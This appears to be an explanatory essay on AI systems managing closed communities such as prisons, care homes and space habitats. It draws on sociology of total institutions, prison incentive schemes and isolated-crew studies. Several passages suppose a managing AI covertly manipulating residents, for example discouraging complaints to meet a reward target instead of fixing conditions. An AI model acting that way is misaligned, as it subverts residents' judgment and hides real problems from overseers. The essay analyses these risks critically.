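# AI management of closed communities: consent, dissent, accountability and the risk of hidden manipulation

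## What is a closed community, and what would it mean for an AI to manage one?

A closed community is a group of people who live in one place under one authority and who cannot leave at will, or can leave only with serious hardship. Examples include prisons, refugee camps, care homes, polar stations and any future space habitats. The residents are the people who live there, whether prisoners, patients or crew. A managing AI is an AI system that sets or strongly shapes the residents' schedules, supplies, movement, information or discipline. The operator is the person or body that deploys the system and can change its goals.

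No known community of this kind is run entirely by an AI, so the evidence has to come from related settings and research. Sociologists have studied what Erving Goffman called total institutions, where people sleep, work and spend their free time under a single authority. Psychologists have studied small, isolated crews. Prisons already use AI for some of their work, and experimenters have measured how much AI systems can change what people believe.

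### Degrees of closure

A community is more closed when it is harder to leave, when residents depend more on one supplier for necessities, and when one authority controls more of their information. These conditions do not always occur together. A refugee may have a phone and fairly free access to information, yet depend on one agency for all their food. A care-home resident may have every legal right to go home but need someone else's help to get out of bed. A polar crew member who volunteered for the job commits no offence by wanting to quit in midwinter, but may have to wait months for an aircraft.

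If one AI system allocates the food, carries the messages and approves the transfers, a resident has to send any complaint about the food through that same system, and may need its approval to go anywhere else.

### Four levels of AI management

An AI can also manage a community to different degrees. It may only collect and sort information about residents. It may recommend actions and leave staff to decide. It may make decisions that take effect unless a human overrides (cancels or replaces) them. Or it may run everything at once, including schedules, supplies, movement, information and discipline, while people at most observe.

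Engineers have drawn up such ladders for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. Later researchers also divided automation into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Prisons supply most of the real examples. At the watching level, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes a system sold by LEO Technologies that listens to prisoners' phone calls and identifies the speakers. The British Ministry of Justice plans tools to uncover secret messages that prisoners send. The ministry's violence predictor, which analyses factors such as a prisoner's age and past violent incidents, comes closer to recommending, because its output informs decisions about supervision. HMPPS's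 *Violence in Prisons Estimator* describes a similar role for the prison service's own tool in England and Wales. Staff use it to compare the risk of violence across their population consistently and to choose who gets extra support. South Korea's prison service wants AI to pick up warning signs of violence, self-harm and escape. In *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (Jung, 2026), Lee Hong-yeon says that people would still decide on treatment and parole.

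Michigan's new classification system matters more for daily life. The state planned to begin a pilot on December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons, with software from the nonprofit Recidiviz. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) explains that a prisoner's security level helps determine how freely they can move, how closely staff supervise them, and which activities, including job training and higher education, are open to them. The new system draws on data continuously, whereas officials previously worked from data they collected at set intervals. The corrections department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but did not explain in its announcement how it reached that figure.

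A risk score used in Louisiana is an example of the deciding level. InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays an investigation of the score by the American newsroom ProPublica. The score put a blind 70-year-old man who used a wheelchair and had no disciplinary violations at moderate risk of reoffending, so he automatically lost his eligibility for parole. Whether crude or advanced, a system decides a person's future if a rule attaches a consequence to its output and nobody has to review that output. If someone with time and authority really makes the decision, the system only recommends.

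*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues more generally that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. It defines five levels by the role left to the user, who may be an operator directing the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. ("Operator" here means a hands-on user, not the body that deploys a managing AI.) The framework has a gap when applied to a closed community, because the user is whoever issues the request, and in a prison that will usually be an officer or a department. A system can sit at the lowest level of autonomy, with an officer approving every step, while the prisoner it affects has no part in the process.

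Only the prison row in the table below rests on documented systems. The other rows are estimates from how such places work.

| Setting | Cost of leaving | Dependence on one supplier | Hold over information | Plausible level of AI management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Very high: escape is a crime | Very high | High: staff can monitor calls and letters | Watching and recommending, occasionally deciding |
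| Refugee camp | Medium to high: rations and legal status may be at stake | High | Low to medium where people have phones | Watching; deciding, if software settles who gets rations |
| Care home | Low in law, often high in practice | High, including medicine and washing | Varies with memory, eyesight and visitors | Watching and recommending |
| Polar station | Low in summer, extreme in winter | Very high | Medium: few links to the outside | Recommending |
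| Space habitat | Extreme | Total, including air | High: few links, perhaps with a delay | Deciding, at least for air and power; the likeliest candidate for running everything |

Ordinary workplaces have gone further than most of these settings in handing management to algorithms. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, defines as delegating managerial functions to algorithms. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig workers in India, lists its usual features: continuous monitoring, constant assessment, automatic decisions, dealing with a system instead of a person, and little transparency. Some platforms, for example, log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. A driver who objects can, with some difficulty, join another platform or find other work. A system with the same five features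 would count as an AI managing a closed community if the people under it could not leave.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Such a system could make bad decisions. It could also change what residents want or believe through manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons.

Suppose an AI managing a care home has the task of getting a resident to take a tablet every evening. It uses rational persuasion if it explains on the bedside screen what the tablet does and what skipping it risks, and answers questions. This succeeds only if the resident still finds the reasons convincing after examining them. Having the tablet arrive with the tea is a nudge, because it makes taking the tablet easy but leaves every option open. The AI deceives the resident if it deliberately causes a false belief, for example by announcing that the doctor rang to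 insist when no doctor rang. It coerces the resident if it removes the acceptable alternatives, for example by keeping the garden door locked until the tablet is gone. It manipulates the resident if it uses months of recorded conversation to pick the hour when the resident is loneliest, then remarks that the family worry. The remark may be true and the door is open, but the AI relies on timing where it should rely on reasons.

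These borders are less firm than the example suggests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts accounts of manipulation into three families, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential account of the bypassing kind defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits framing tricks and misdirection but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people notice.

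The pressure account probably matters most where people cannot leave. In its standard example, from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course agrees to take it because refusing would upset the doctor and the patient wants to stay on good terms. The doctor's displeasure weighs more on a prisoner or a winter crew member, who cannot find another doctor as a patient outside could. At some point it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to resist it, which is roughly where some philosophers say coercion begins. Dependence can therefore make mild pressure severe even when the system's behavior stays the same.

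Philosophers also argue about nudges. Defenders point out that someone has to frame every choice. A surgeon, for example, must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The encyclopedia's reply is that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. A managing AI would set nearly every default in a resident's day. Someone has to choose the mealtimes, but that doesn't make every purpose behind the choice acceptable.

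### Four axes for describing AI manipulation

Definitions of manipulation written for people tend to assume that the manipulator has a motive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead describes manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For example, developers might reward an AI in training when a prison wing records fewer complaints.

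A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a causal diagram that links the system's actions, what those actions affect, and its reward. If a path runs from the actions to the reward through some fact about people, the system has an incentive to control that fact. Here one path runs through the prisoners' food and heating, which the AI could improve, and another runs through their willingness to complain. The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may never discover it in training.

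On this account, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, whether or not it has an inner life. One possible test is to alter the effect of its messages and see whether it changes them to keep their influence.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking people whether they knew, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

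Judging harm requires a comparison with how people would have fared otherwise, which is hard because people change anyway, often for the better. It is harder still in a closed community, because if every prisoner on the wing lives under the same AI, there is nobody there living without it to compare them with. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by separating outcome harm from process harm, which is the wrong of subverting someone's judgment, whatever the result. The care-home resident may be healthier because of the tablet and still have suffered a process harm. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

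### Two dangers

An operator can use a managing AI to control residents. For example, a prison governor who wants fewer complaints could order the system to discourage them. An AI with the objective of reducing complaints could also manipulate residents without being ordered to, if discouraging complaints is easier than fixing the heating. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between these two cases and concentrate on unintended manipulation. They add that a system can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the human writing in its training data.

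The difference affects how easily an investigator can find out what went wrong. If the governor gave an order, there is an instruction to discover and a person to question, but if the objective was at fault, the investigator may find only a reasonable-looking target and staff who meant well. The two cases can also overlap, since a governor who sees complaints falling has little reason to ask why.

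Residents may be unable to tell which danger they face, or whether they face one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt helps if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. A care home resident would see the same words on the screen in both cases.

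### Sensay Island

The most explicit attempt so far to put an AI in charge of a place is Sensay Island, in the Philippine province of Palawan. Dan Thomson, founder of the British chatbot company Sensay, announced it in 2025 as a self-declared micronation. Palamountain (2025), in *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation*, reported plans for a cabinet of 17 chatbots that imitate historical figures, with Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Nelson Mandela as justice minister, and for a charter that promises residents freedom of thought, expression and assembly.

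People who register as "e-residents" are to submit proposals online. The chatbots each state a view, review one another's points and vote. VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?* quotes the company describing a "consensus protocol" that combines their views into a final decision. A Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents can step in against decisions that pose existential risks or fundamentally contradict human values. That is a strange threshold for a safeguard, because everyday decisions in a closed community, such as those about rooms, rations, work shifts and visits, would hardly ever reach it.

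There has been little to override. McBride's *He declared a new country governed by AI* reported in May 2026 that the island had one inhabitant, a groundskeeper called Mike, though by Thomson's count about 12,000 people had registered an interest in residency. Thomson said he held a lease and development rights but did not respond to a request to confirm the documents. The island has no international recognition.

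Sensay Island shows that the idea attracts interest and that someone is willing to write it down as a constitution, but it shows almost nothing about life under a managing AI. Even the AI-managed shop in San Francisco has had real customers to deal with. The island's e-residents live elsewhere, don't depend on it for anything and can lose interest without consequence, so it is about as far from a closed community as a project with its own territory can be.

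The project shows how much power an operator keeps after claiming to give it up. In Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025), Thomson said that he stayed hands-off to minimise bias, and also that nobody wanted an "AI Hitler". By May 2026 he was telling McBride that there wasn't really a line, and that if the e-residents voted in Stalin and Hitler, that was the experiment. Thomson decides which position holds. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the founding principles "deeply anti-democratic" for much the same reason, since one founder and one company stand behind the whole arrangement.

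Thomson expects the human role to shrink once the council has bank cards and crypto wallets and can hire its own contractors. For now, its decisions take effect only if a person carries them out, and he admits it is difficult to find someone impartial who will follow all of them exactly.

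## How do institutions control people whose whole lives they run?

Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how prisons, mental hospitals, barracks and monasteries run people's whole days. Their work describes methods of control that a managing AI could take over, and explains why those methods have never worked completely when humans used them.

### Goffman's total institutions

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent about a year in the mid-1950s at St Elizabeths, a federal mental hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 patients. Officially he was an assistant to the athletic director, but he spent his days with the patients and kept his distance from the staff. His book *Asylums* followed in 1961. Its opening essay, which Charles Bernstein later cut up to make the poem in Bernstein and Goffman's *Asylum(s)*, describes what institutions that run people's whole lives have in common.

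Goffman's definition includes more than a single authority over sleep, work and free time. MacKenzie and Porter, in *Totalizing Institutions, Critique and Resistance*, list the other features: residents do things in batches, officials impose the timetable from above, and everything serves a single plan. There is also a sharp split between a small staff, who go home after eight hours, and the large group of residents they manage. The staff control what residents know, and may withhold a diagnosis or the likely length of a stay. They also decide who gets to speak to anyone senior. On one hospital ward, patients in the lower privilege groups who had no physical symptoms hardly ever spoke to the doctor unless he asked for them. The attendants called those who kept trying "worry warts" and "bird dogs".

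Control begins on arrival. Staff weigh, photograph, search and number newcomers, and take away their clothes, belongings and sometimes their names. Goffman calls this the mortification of the self. He argues that people's sense of who they are depends on outside supports, such as a job, a private room, or the freedom to put off dinner for ten minutes to finish something. The institution removes these supports, often without meaning any harm. Afterwards an adult has to ask before shaving, telephoning or posting a letter, and the staff can refuse, tease or forget.

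Protest makes things worse, through what Goffman calls looping. Someone outside an institution who has to obey a humiliating order can at least sulk, but inside, staff punish the sulking. Staff can also use what a person does in one part of life against them in another. When a patient stays calm and reasonable at a case conference, the doctors may bring up his apathy at recreation, or a bitter letter that his sibling passed on to the hospital. In Goffman's day, staff relied on nurses and relatives to report such things. A managing AI that held every resident's messages, purchases and movements in one database could use them this way routinely. Systems that monitor prison phone calls already gather some of this material.

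Staff next offer a few clear rewards for obedience, mostly things the resident used to take for granted, such as choosing how to have coffee or when to talk. Goffman insists that these privileges are only the absence of deprivations that nobody outside expects to suffer. Small comforts then take on enormous importance. Goffman quotes Herman Melville's description of sailors who lived for their daily tot of spirits, and of a navy that punished trivial offences by stopping it.

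Residents respond with what Goffman called "secondary adjustments", ways of getting forbidden satisfactions, or permitted ones by forbidden means, without openly challenging the staff. A prisoner might trade cigarettes or brew alcohol. The goods matter less to him than the proof that he still has some control over his surroundings. Some residents withdraw, some rebel and some adopt the staff's view of them, but Goffman thought that most "play it cool", mixing several responses to try to get out undamaged. Residents rarely develop much solidarity. Two or three patients can keep a secret, but an attendant usually finds out what a whole ward knows.

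This account rests on thin fieldwork. Goffman observed one hospital closely, gathered no statistics, and took the rest from memoirs, novels and other people's studies. Such examples can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. He concedes that none of the features he describes is unique to total institutions and that none seems to occur in all of them. His material also shows how much a newcomer's background matters. For example, young men from Shetland settled easily into the cramped life of merchant ships because life on the islands was even more restricted. The essay is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a prediction of how a particular institution will affect people.

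### Guards have to bargain

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the most famous evidence about guards, but it is too flawed to support the lesson textbooks drew from it, that this kind of power corrupts almost anyone. Philip Zimbardo's team had students play guards and prisoners in a university basement. Some guards became abusive, and the team stopped the experiment after six days. Thibault Le Texier searched the archives for a 2019 article and found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and had written some of their conclusions in advance. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a prison study with the BBC without such coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

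Sykes (1958), in *The Society of Captives*, studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey because it was the nearest thing to a totalitarian system in American life. About 300 staff governed some 1,200 men. Sykes argues that the guards never had total power in practice, although they formally held it, since they made the accusations, judged them and could call on armed force.

The prisoners accepted that the guards were entitled to give orders, but felt no moral duty to obey, so the staff needed force, threats or bribes every time they wanted compliance. Force could move a man from one cell to another, but it couldn't make him cook a decent dinner for 1,200 people, and the prison needed its prisoners to cook, clean and work. The available rewards and punishments were weak too, because the men had already lost most of what they valued. The guards also spent all day among the prisoners. They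 made friends, traded favours and let trusted prisoners take over some of their duties. A guard whose superiors judged him by how quiet his block was had good reason to overlook small offences if the men kept order in return.

Glaser and Fry (1987) later found support for the claim in three California prisons, and cite a survey at a federal prison in Fort Worth that also confirmed it. They reject a challenge from Auburn prison in New York, arguing that its statistics were unsuitable. *The Hidden Life of Polish Prisons* describes administrators who kept a minimum of order by recognising the unofficial "rights" of the leading prisoners, who stifled disobedience by the others. Administrators who withdrew those rights risked a riot. This bargain limits the power of the staff, but it can leave weaker prisoners at the mercy of stronger ones.

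### What changes when software does the guards' work

Software would remove the limits that come from a guard's position, such as friendships with prisoners, the risk of being taken hostage and fatigue from keeping records. It could also make the weak rewards more effective, for example by giving a prisoner ten extra minutes of phone calls within a minute of the behaviour being encouraged.

Prisons would still need prisoners' labour until machines also did the cooking and cleaning. A prisoner who feels no duty to obey an officer has no obvious reason to feel one towards a program. Prisoners could still stop work together, and the operator would then have to negotiate. So bargaining between prisoners and the operator would probably survive, but the everyday bargaining in which an officer who knows a man decides to let something go would probably disappear. An operator could program some leniency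 into the system, but could then remove it for everybody overnight, whereas a whole staff of guards has seldom been so easy to change.

Residents would no doubt look for new secondary adjustments and learn what the sensors miss, but many of the old ones worked because somebody chose not to notice them.

Prisoners had begun to lose the chance to bargain before AI arrived. Ben Crewe, a criminologist at Cambridge, interviewed a prisoner he calls Nathan, who said he could talk to an officer, negotiate with him or even manipulate him, but that above that level, in security and administration, it was "a faceless contact". *Depth, weight, tightness* (Crewe, 2011) quotes the interview and describes a kind of control that depends more on paperwork than on force.

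### Soft power in English prisons

In the 1970s and 1980s many British prisons were filthy and violent, and some staff beat prisoners or ignored their emergency bells. Conditions had improved greatly by the time of Crewe's research. Officers were friendlier, and prisoners feared them less often. Yet prisoners with long experience described the new regime as "softer but shitter", or as easier but still hard.

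*Soft power in prison* (Crewe, 2011) describes how soft power had replaced much of the force used in prison. Soft power leads prisoners to regulate themselves, so staff seldom need to give a direct order. Officers' comments in each prisoner's wing file can affect his privileges, prison job, security category and chances of early release. One man pointed out that if he swore at an officer and both forgot about it the next day, the entry would still be there when he applied for a good job.

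Officers tended to misjudge what they were doing when they wrote comments in prisoners' files. One compared a comment to a bad school report. Another preferred comments to formal charges because comments lasted longer. Unlike a comment, a formal charge also leads to a hearing where the prisoner can answer it.

Much of this control comes from uncertainty. Prisoners often did not know which behaviour counted, so they treated everything as if it might. One thought about whom he walked with at exercise and what he put on his cell walls. Another complained that a man who kept to himself was said to have an "attitude problem", while a man who mixed was assumed to be up to no good. Decision-makers often overlooked the officers' comments when they assessed risk, but Crewe points out that prisoners couldn't be sure of this, so they behaved as if every line would be read. Uncertainty can therefore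 control behaviour that nobody is monitoring. A managing AI could have the same effect with most of its sensors switched off, provided the residents didn't know which ones.

Prisons also controlled people through psychologists' assessments. On a course about offending behaviour, a tutor asked a man called Martin how he would react on meeting an ex-girlfriend with her new partner. Martin said he would say hello. The tutor didn't believe him, so Martin said he would buy the man a drink and attack him with the glass. The tutor replied that this was what he had expected. Crewe found many prisoners who invented a version of themselves to satisfy the system. An AI trained on records like these would learn what prisoners think assessors want to hear, and might mark down anyone who gave a plain answer.

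Prisoners also had to show enthusiasm for their own reform, not just obey. Attendance at courses was voluntary only in a narrow sense because, as one prisoner said, "if you don't go on them, you don't get out".

Criminologists already described imprisonment in terms of its depth (how far security and time separate a prisoner from freedom) and its weight (how heavily it bears down on him). Crewe adds "tightness", for power that grips a person closely and anonymously and makes him afraid of moving the wrong way. His later teaching slides quote a prisoner on this kind of power, "They stab you in the back, with a keyboard." Crewe describes modern English prisons as "lighter but tighter" than their predecessors.

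The research covers mostly men's prisons in England and Wales, and relies on interviews with people who had good reason to resent their assessors. *Soft power in prison* mentions the Stanford experiment, but its argument doesn't depend on it. Tightness probably mattered most to men with no fixed release date, who then made up more than one in seven prisoners. Many prisoners spoke well of the courses and wanted more psychological help, and few wished to return to a time when nobody took any interest in them. *The contemporary pains of imprisonment* (Bridges, 2019) applied Crewe's categories in six interviews at HMP Grendon, a prison organised as therapeutic communities. Self-government there extended the institution's control but also reduced the pain of imprisonment.

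Even so, this is the closest human precedent for quiet control by a managing AI. Nobody had to threaten anyone, and most officers meant no harm. The prison kept a record, attached consequences to it and left the prisoner to guess how the two were connected. Software that rescores people continuously, as Michigan's new classification system is meant to do, would remove the gaps between reviews, so people would always be under assessment.

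A few men escaped this control by giving up their televisions, and sometimes their mattresses, so that the staff had nothing to take away. This wouldn't work for a resident of a space habitat, who couldn't give up air.

### Control by managed rewards

The incentives scheme in English prisons was vague about what it rewarded, but behavioural psychologists had earlier tried to be exact. Wexler, an American law professor who wrote about the legal side of their methods in the 1970s, explains that behaviour becomes more frequent when good consequences follow it and fades when they stop. A token economy applies this principle to a whole ward. Staff list the behaviour they want and reward it with tokens or points, which residents can exchange for goods and privileges. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin developed the best-known early version at Anna State Hospital in Illinois in the 1960s. The US Bureau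 of Prisons began its own in 1965 at a training school in Washington, where boys could earn better rooms and civilian clothes.

In September 1972 the Bureau extended the approach to adults with START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training) at its medical centre in Springfield, Missouri. Without asking for their consent, it enrolled men whom other federal prisons kept in long-term segregation because they repeatedly attacked people or broke rules. The programme aimed to make them fit for life in an ordinary prison, a much smaller goal than making them fit for life outside.

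GAO's *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 review by Congress's auditors, explains how it worked. Every day staff marked each man "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in twelve areas, from personal hygiene to recreation. After an orientation week, he had to collect enough good days to pass through seven levels, and reaching the eighth made him eligible for transfer. The first level required 20 good days, the second 25 and each of the others 30. Later levels also required unbroken runs, up to 20 good days in a row within the last 25. A man with no bad days would need 195 days, or about six and a half months, but the staff expected most men to take eight or nine months.

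Promotion brought small increases in pay and comfort. Pay in the unit's brush factory rose from 21 to 31 cents an hour. Men at the bottom could shower twice a week, those in the middle three times, and those near the top every day. This fits Goffman's remark about privileges, since the reward near the top was a daily shower, which most free people take for granted.

*Clonce v. Richardson* (Oliver, 1974), the court ruling on the programme, lists facts that the prisoners and the Bureau had agreed on. Staff continually monitored the men's actions and conversations to judge their progress. During orientation, a man could have a Bible and his hometown newspaper, but no political or educational reading. If he refused to take part, he stayed at the orientation level for up to a year. GAO staff met one such man, who left his cell for two hours of recreation a week and for the few minutes it took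 to collect his meals.

It is hard to tell whether START worked. GAO counted 23 participants, though the court's opinion gives 19. Staff counted ten men as having completed the programme, including three who had only reached the upper levels when it closed. By August 1974 four of the ten were back in long-term segregation, and the former manager judged that the other six had adjusted acceptably. The programme had no comparison group. Men at the lower levels also influenced those higher up, who lived in the same building, by jeering at them and urging them to fight the programme.

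The Bureau ended START in March 1974, while the prisoners' lawsuit was under way, saying it had too few suitable men to justify the cost. GAO estimated that the programme cost about $46 a day per prisoner, compared with $21 for the medical centre as a whole. The unit had one officer for every two men. The expense that helped to close START would be a much weaker obstacle to a modern successor, because cameras and software could mark twelve kinds of behaviour every day, and hundreds more for little extra cost.

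A related unit at Marion, Illinois, shows how easily treatment of this kind can become punishment for dissent. The prison set up the unit after a work stoppage in July 1972. By February 1974 the unit had held 134 men, and GAO found that for 51 of them, the files listed the stoppage as the only reason for their placement. The Bureau's policy called for clear goals and a system of levels, but the unit had almost none of either, and some men said they didn't know what they had to do to get out.

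### What the courts decided

The START prisoners argued that the Bureau had no right to put them through the programme. Three outside experts, including Azrin, examined the programme for the court. One was broadly favourable, one was broadly unfavourable, and the third approved of such programmes but insisted that all of them should be voluntary.

Judge John Oliver ruled on a narrower point in July 1974. The Bureau had to give a prisoner at least the kind of hearing that the Supreme Court had just required for serious prison discipline before moving him into START or anything like it. The Bureau had argued that the programme was treatment and that the men were coming from segregation anyway. Oliver held that the test was whether the transfer brought a major change in the conditions of confinement, whatever the Bureau called the programme. He found that it did, because prisoners were constantly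 monitored and pressed to change their attitudes in return for ordinary privileges.

The judge dismissed the other questions as moot because START had closed, including whether a prisoner could withdraw without penalty and whether the programme violated privacy, free speech or the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. He also remarked that a prisoner might have no constitutional right to prevent such an experiment. The ruling therefore supports a hearing before a prisoner is transferred into a programme of managed rewards, but offers very little guidance on how prisoners may be treated once they are in it. By the same logic, an operator that brought in a managing AI without moving anybody could argue that no hearing was needed because nobody had been transferred, although residents could answer that their conditions had changed as much as if they had been.

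*Wyatt v. Stickney*, a case about Bryce Hospital, a state mental hospital in Alabama, reached further into daily life. In March 1971 a federal court held that patients committed against their will had a constitutional right to individual treatment that gave them a realistic chance of being cured or improving. The court's later *Order and Decree* repeats this passage. *Eckerhart v. Hensley* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, identifies the 1971 decision as the first to recognise such a right.

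The Alabama court then set detailed standards in 1972. Patients were entitled to basics such as a comfortable bed, a place for their belongings and regular exercise. The hospital could not make them do its maintenance work, or make privileges and release depend on such work. A companion part of *Wyatt v. Stickney* gave residents of a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities a right to suitable education, whatever their age or degree of disability.

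These rules took away rewards that token economies relied on. Staff can't make a patient earn a bed he already has a right to. They can still reward him with extras, but these may not motivate someone who has little interest in them, and supporters of token economies worried that the most withdrawn patients would lose out. The same principle would prevent a managing AI from using anything residents have by right as a reward.

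### People who enter willingly

START's participants had no choice, but many people enter strict institutions voluntarily. The British sociologist Susie Scott calls places such as rehabilitation clinics and spiritual retreats "reinventive institutions" because members join them to become somebody different. They want the timetable and the rules. Much of the control comes from other members, who watch one another, compare progress and reward the right attitude.

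This is a serious correction to the picture of staff imposing themselves on unwilling inmates, and Goffman partly anticipated it. He included convents and monasteries in his scheme and noted that nuns and monks seek out restrictions that would humiliate a prisoner. He added that a recruit who enters voluntarily has usually already begun to let go of the outside world.

We can infer little from willing entry about what happens when someone has second thoughts, though. People can leave most retreats soon after they change their minds. A polar station's winter crew are also volunteers, but they usually can't leave until the season ends. They might welcome a managing AI and hold one another to its schedule without being told to. A crew member who stopped believing in the arrangement would have to keep living with both the system and its supporters.

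## What does isolation do to crews, and to their readiness to speak up?

Isolated crews are small teams that live together for weeks or months in places such as polar stations and simulated spacecraft. Researchers have followed some of them almost week by week, which is rare in other closed communities. Crew members ought to find it relatively easy to raise problems and get them dealt with, because they applied for the job, usually had to pass psychological screening, and work under organisations that want them to do well. If even they keep problems to themselves, or speak up without result, a prisoner or a care-home resident will probably find it harder to speak up and be heard.

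### Six men in a sealed chamber

Mars-500, a simulated return trip to Mars, ran in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Three Russians, two Europeans and a Chinese volunteer spent 520 days in connected modules with a total volume of 550 cubic metres. They had limited food and water and worked under mission controllers. For most of the trip, their messages took as long to arrive as they would have between Mars and Earth. Basner, Dinges and colleagues gave the men weekly questionnaires on mood, depression and conflict, tested their alertness, and tracked their sleep with wrist monitors (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014).

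On average the crew did well. They slept about 7.4 hours a day and reported little stress, and all six stayed to the end although any of them could have quit. But the men differed widely. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, though mostly too few to count as even mild depression. Another developed insomnia and made nearly two-thirds of the crew's lapses on the alertness test. Two more drifted from the common schedule, one by living on a 25-hour day and the other by splitting his sleep in two. For a fifth of the mission, those two were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept. Basner and colleagues judged only two of the six free of both disturbed behaviour and psychological distress.

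The questionnaires picked up only part of this. Three men ticked none of the twenty symptoms of depression on any of their 74 weekly forms. One was among the two men the researchers counted as free of trouble, though he rated himself more tired than almost anyone else in the crew. The other two were the men whose sleep had drifted. When crew members named the people they talked to most, after the mission, one of these two was on nobody's list. A form with no symptoms ticked could come from a contented man or from one who had quietly moved to the edge of the group.

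Before the isolation began, the men had also taken a test of how much they presented themselves in a flattering light. The man who later reported depression scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. Basner and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the others had similar symptoms and did not report them. This may be right, but the man with insomnia had one of the two highest scores and still reported a third of all the conflicts. Six people are too few to show how well such a test predicts who will speak up.

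A managing AI that relied on the depression forms would have recorded three men as having no symptoms. It might also have concluded that the two men who reported 85 percent of the conflicts were causing them, when they may have been more willing to mention conflict.

Astronauts may also keep quiet about symptoms for fear of losing their flight status. *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration* lists this fear as one of several possible explanations for their low recorded rates of anxiety and depression. Crewe found that English prisoners made a similar calculation about their wing files. In both cases, the people who offer help also keep the records used to decide what happens to the astronaut or prisoner.

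### Anger at the people outside

The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. The American psychiatrist Nick Kanas had already described this pattern in *Socio-Cultural Issues During Long Duration Space Missions* (1991), where he wrote that space crews displace tension and anger onto colleagues and families on Earth, which damages communication with the ground. The idea is that when crew members are furious with a colleague, it is safer to snap at someone over the radio than to argue with a person they will share a table with for months.

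Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023), in *The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, looked for signs of displacement, in which crews unload their stress on mission control. They studied mission control's daily conversations with 15 Russian cosmonauts, who spent 116 to 340 days on the International Space Station, and sorted the cosmonauts' statements into categories such as planning, complaint and confrontation. On days with a heavy workload, the cosmonauts expressed negative emotions five times as often as on ordinary days, were confrontational more than four times as often and complained more than three times as often. The researchers take this as evidence of displacement.

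Some of it has a simpler explanation. Mission control helps set the workload, so a cosmonaut who complains to the ground about an impossible schedule may be complaining to the right people. Supolkina and colleagues' own paper supports this reading. They cite earlier research in which crews found ground staff overbearing, and they report that some cosmonauts avoided contact sessions because the help felt like paternalism. Experienced crews wanted more independence and sometimes proposed better ways to use their time, but ground staff did not always agree. The Mars-500 questionnaire doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it recorded whether a conflict had occurred and whether it was over, but not what it was about.

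Probably both happen. But displacement gives an operator a respectable reason to discount any complaint. A managing AI that labeled complaints "displaced tension" could dismiss residents as easily as Goffman's attendants dismissed their "worry warts", and its label would sound more scientific. The only protection is for someone to check whether the schedule really was impossible.

Contact with the ground also changes as crews run more of their own affairs. A crew near Mars would have to do so, because a message can take more than twenty minutes to arrive. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* links this autonomy, together with the delay, to what psychologists call detachment, which can lower morale and encourage groupthink. Detached crews express less emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Living on the edge*, and may come to collectively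 resist the ground's advice and decisions.

This makes silence hard to interpret. The Mars-500 crew reported about half as many conflicts with mission control in the second half of the mission as in the first. Relations may have improved, and Basner and colleagues suggest that greater autonomy might reduce such conflicts. Or the men may have stopped expecting much from the people outside. An overseer who sees only the number of complaints can't tell which explanation is right.

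Outside oversight therefore needs information beyond what the crew chooses to send. It would probably also help if complaints went to people who don't write the schedule, which is one argument for independent inspection. Even then, a crew that has come to think in terms of "us" and "them" may see a member who writes to an inspector as disloyal. A managing AI on board would also answer questions at once, while the humans meant to supervise it would take most of an hour to reply.

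### Winter in Antarctica

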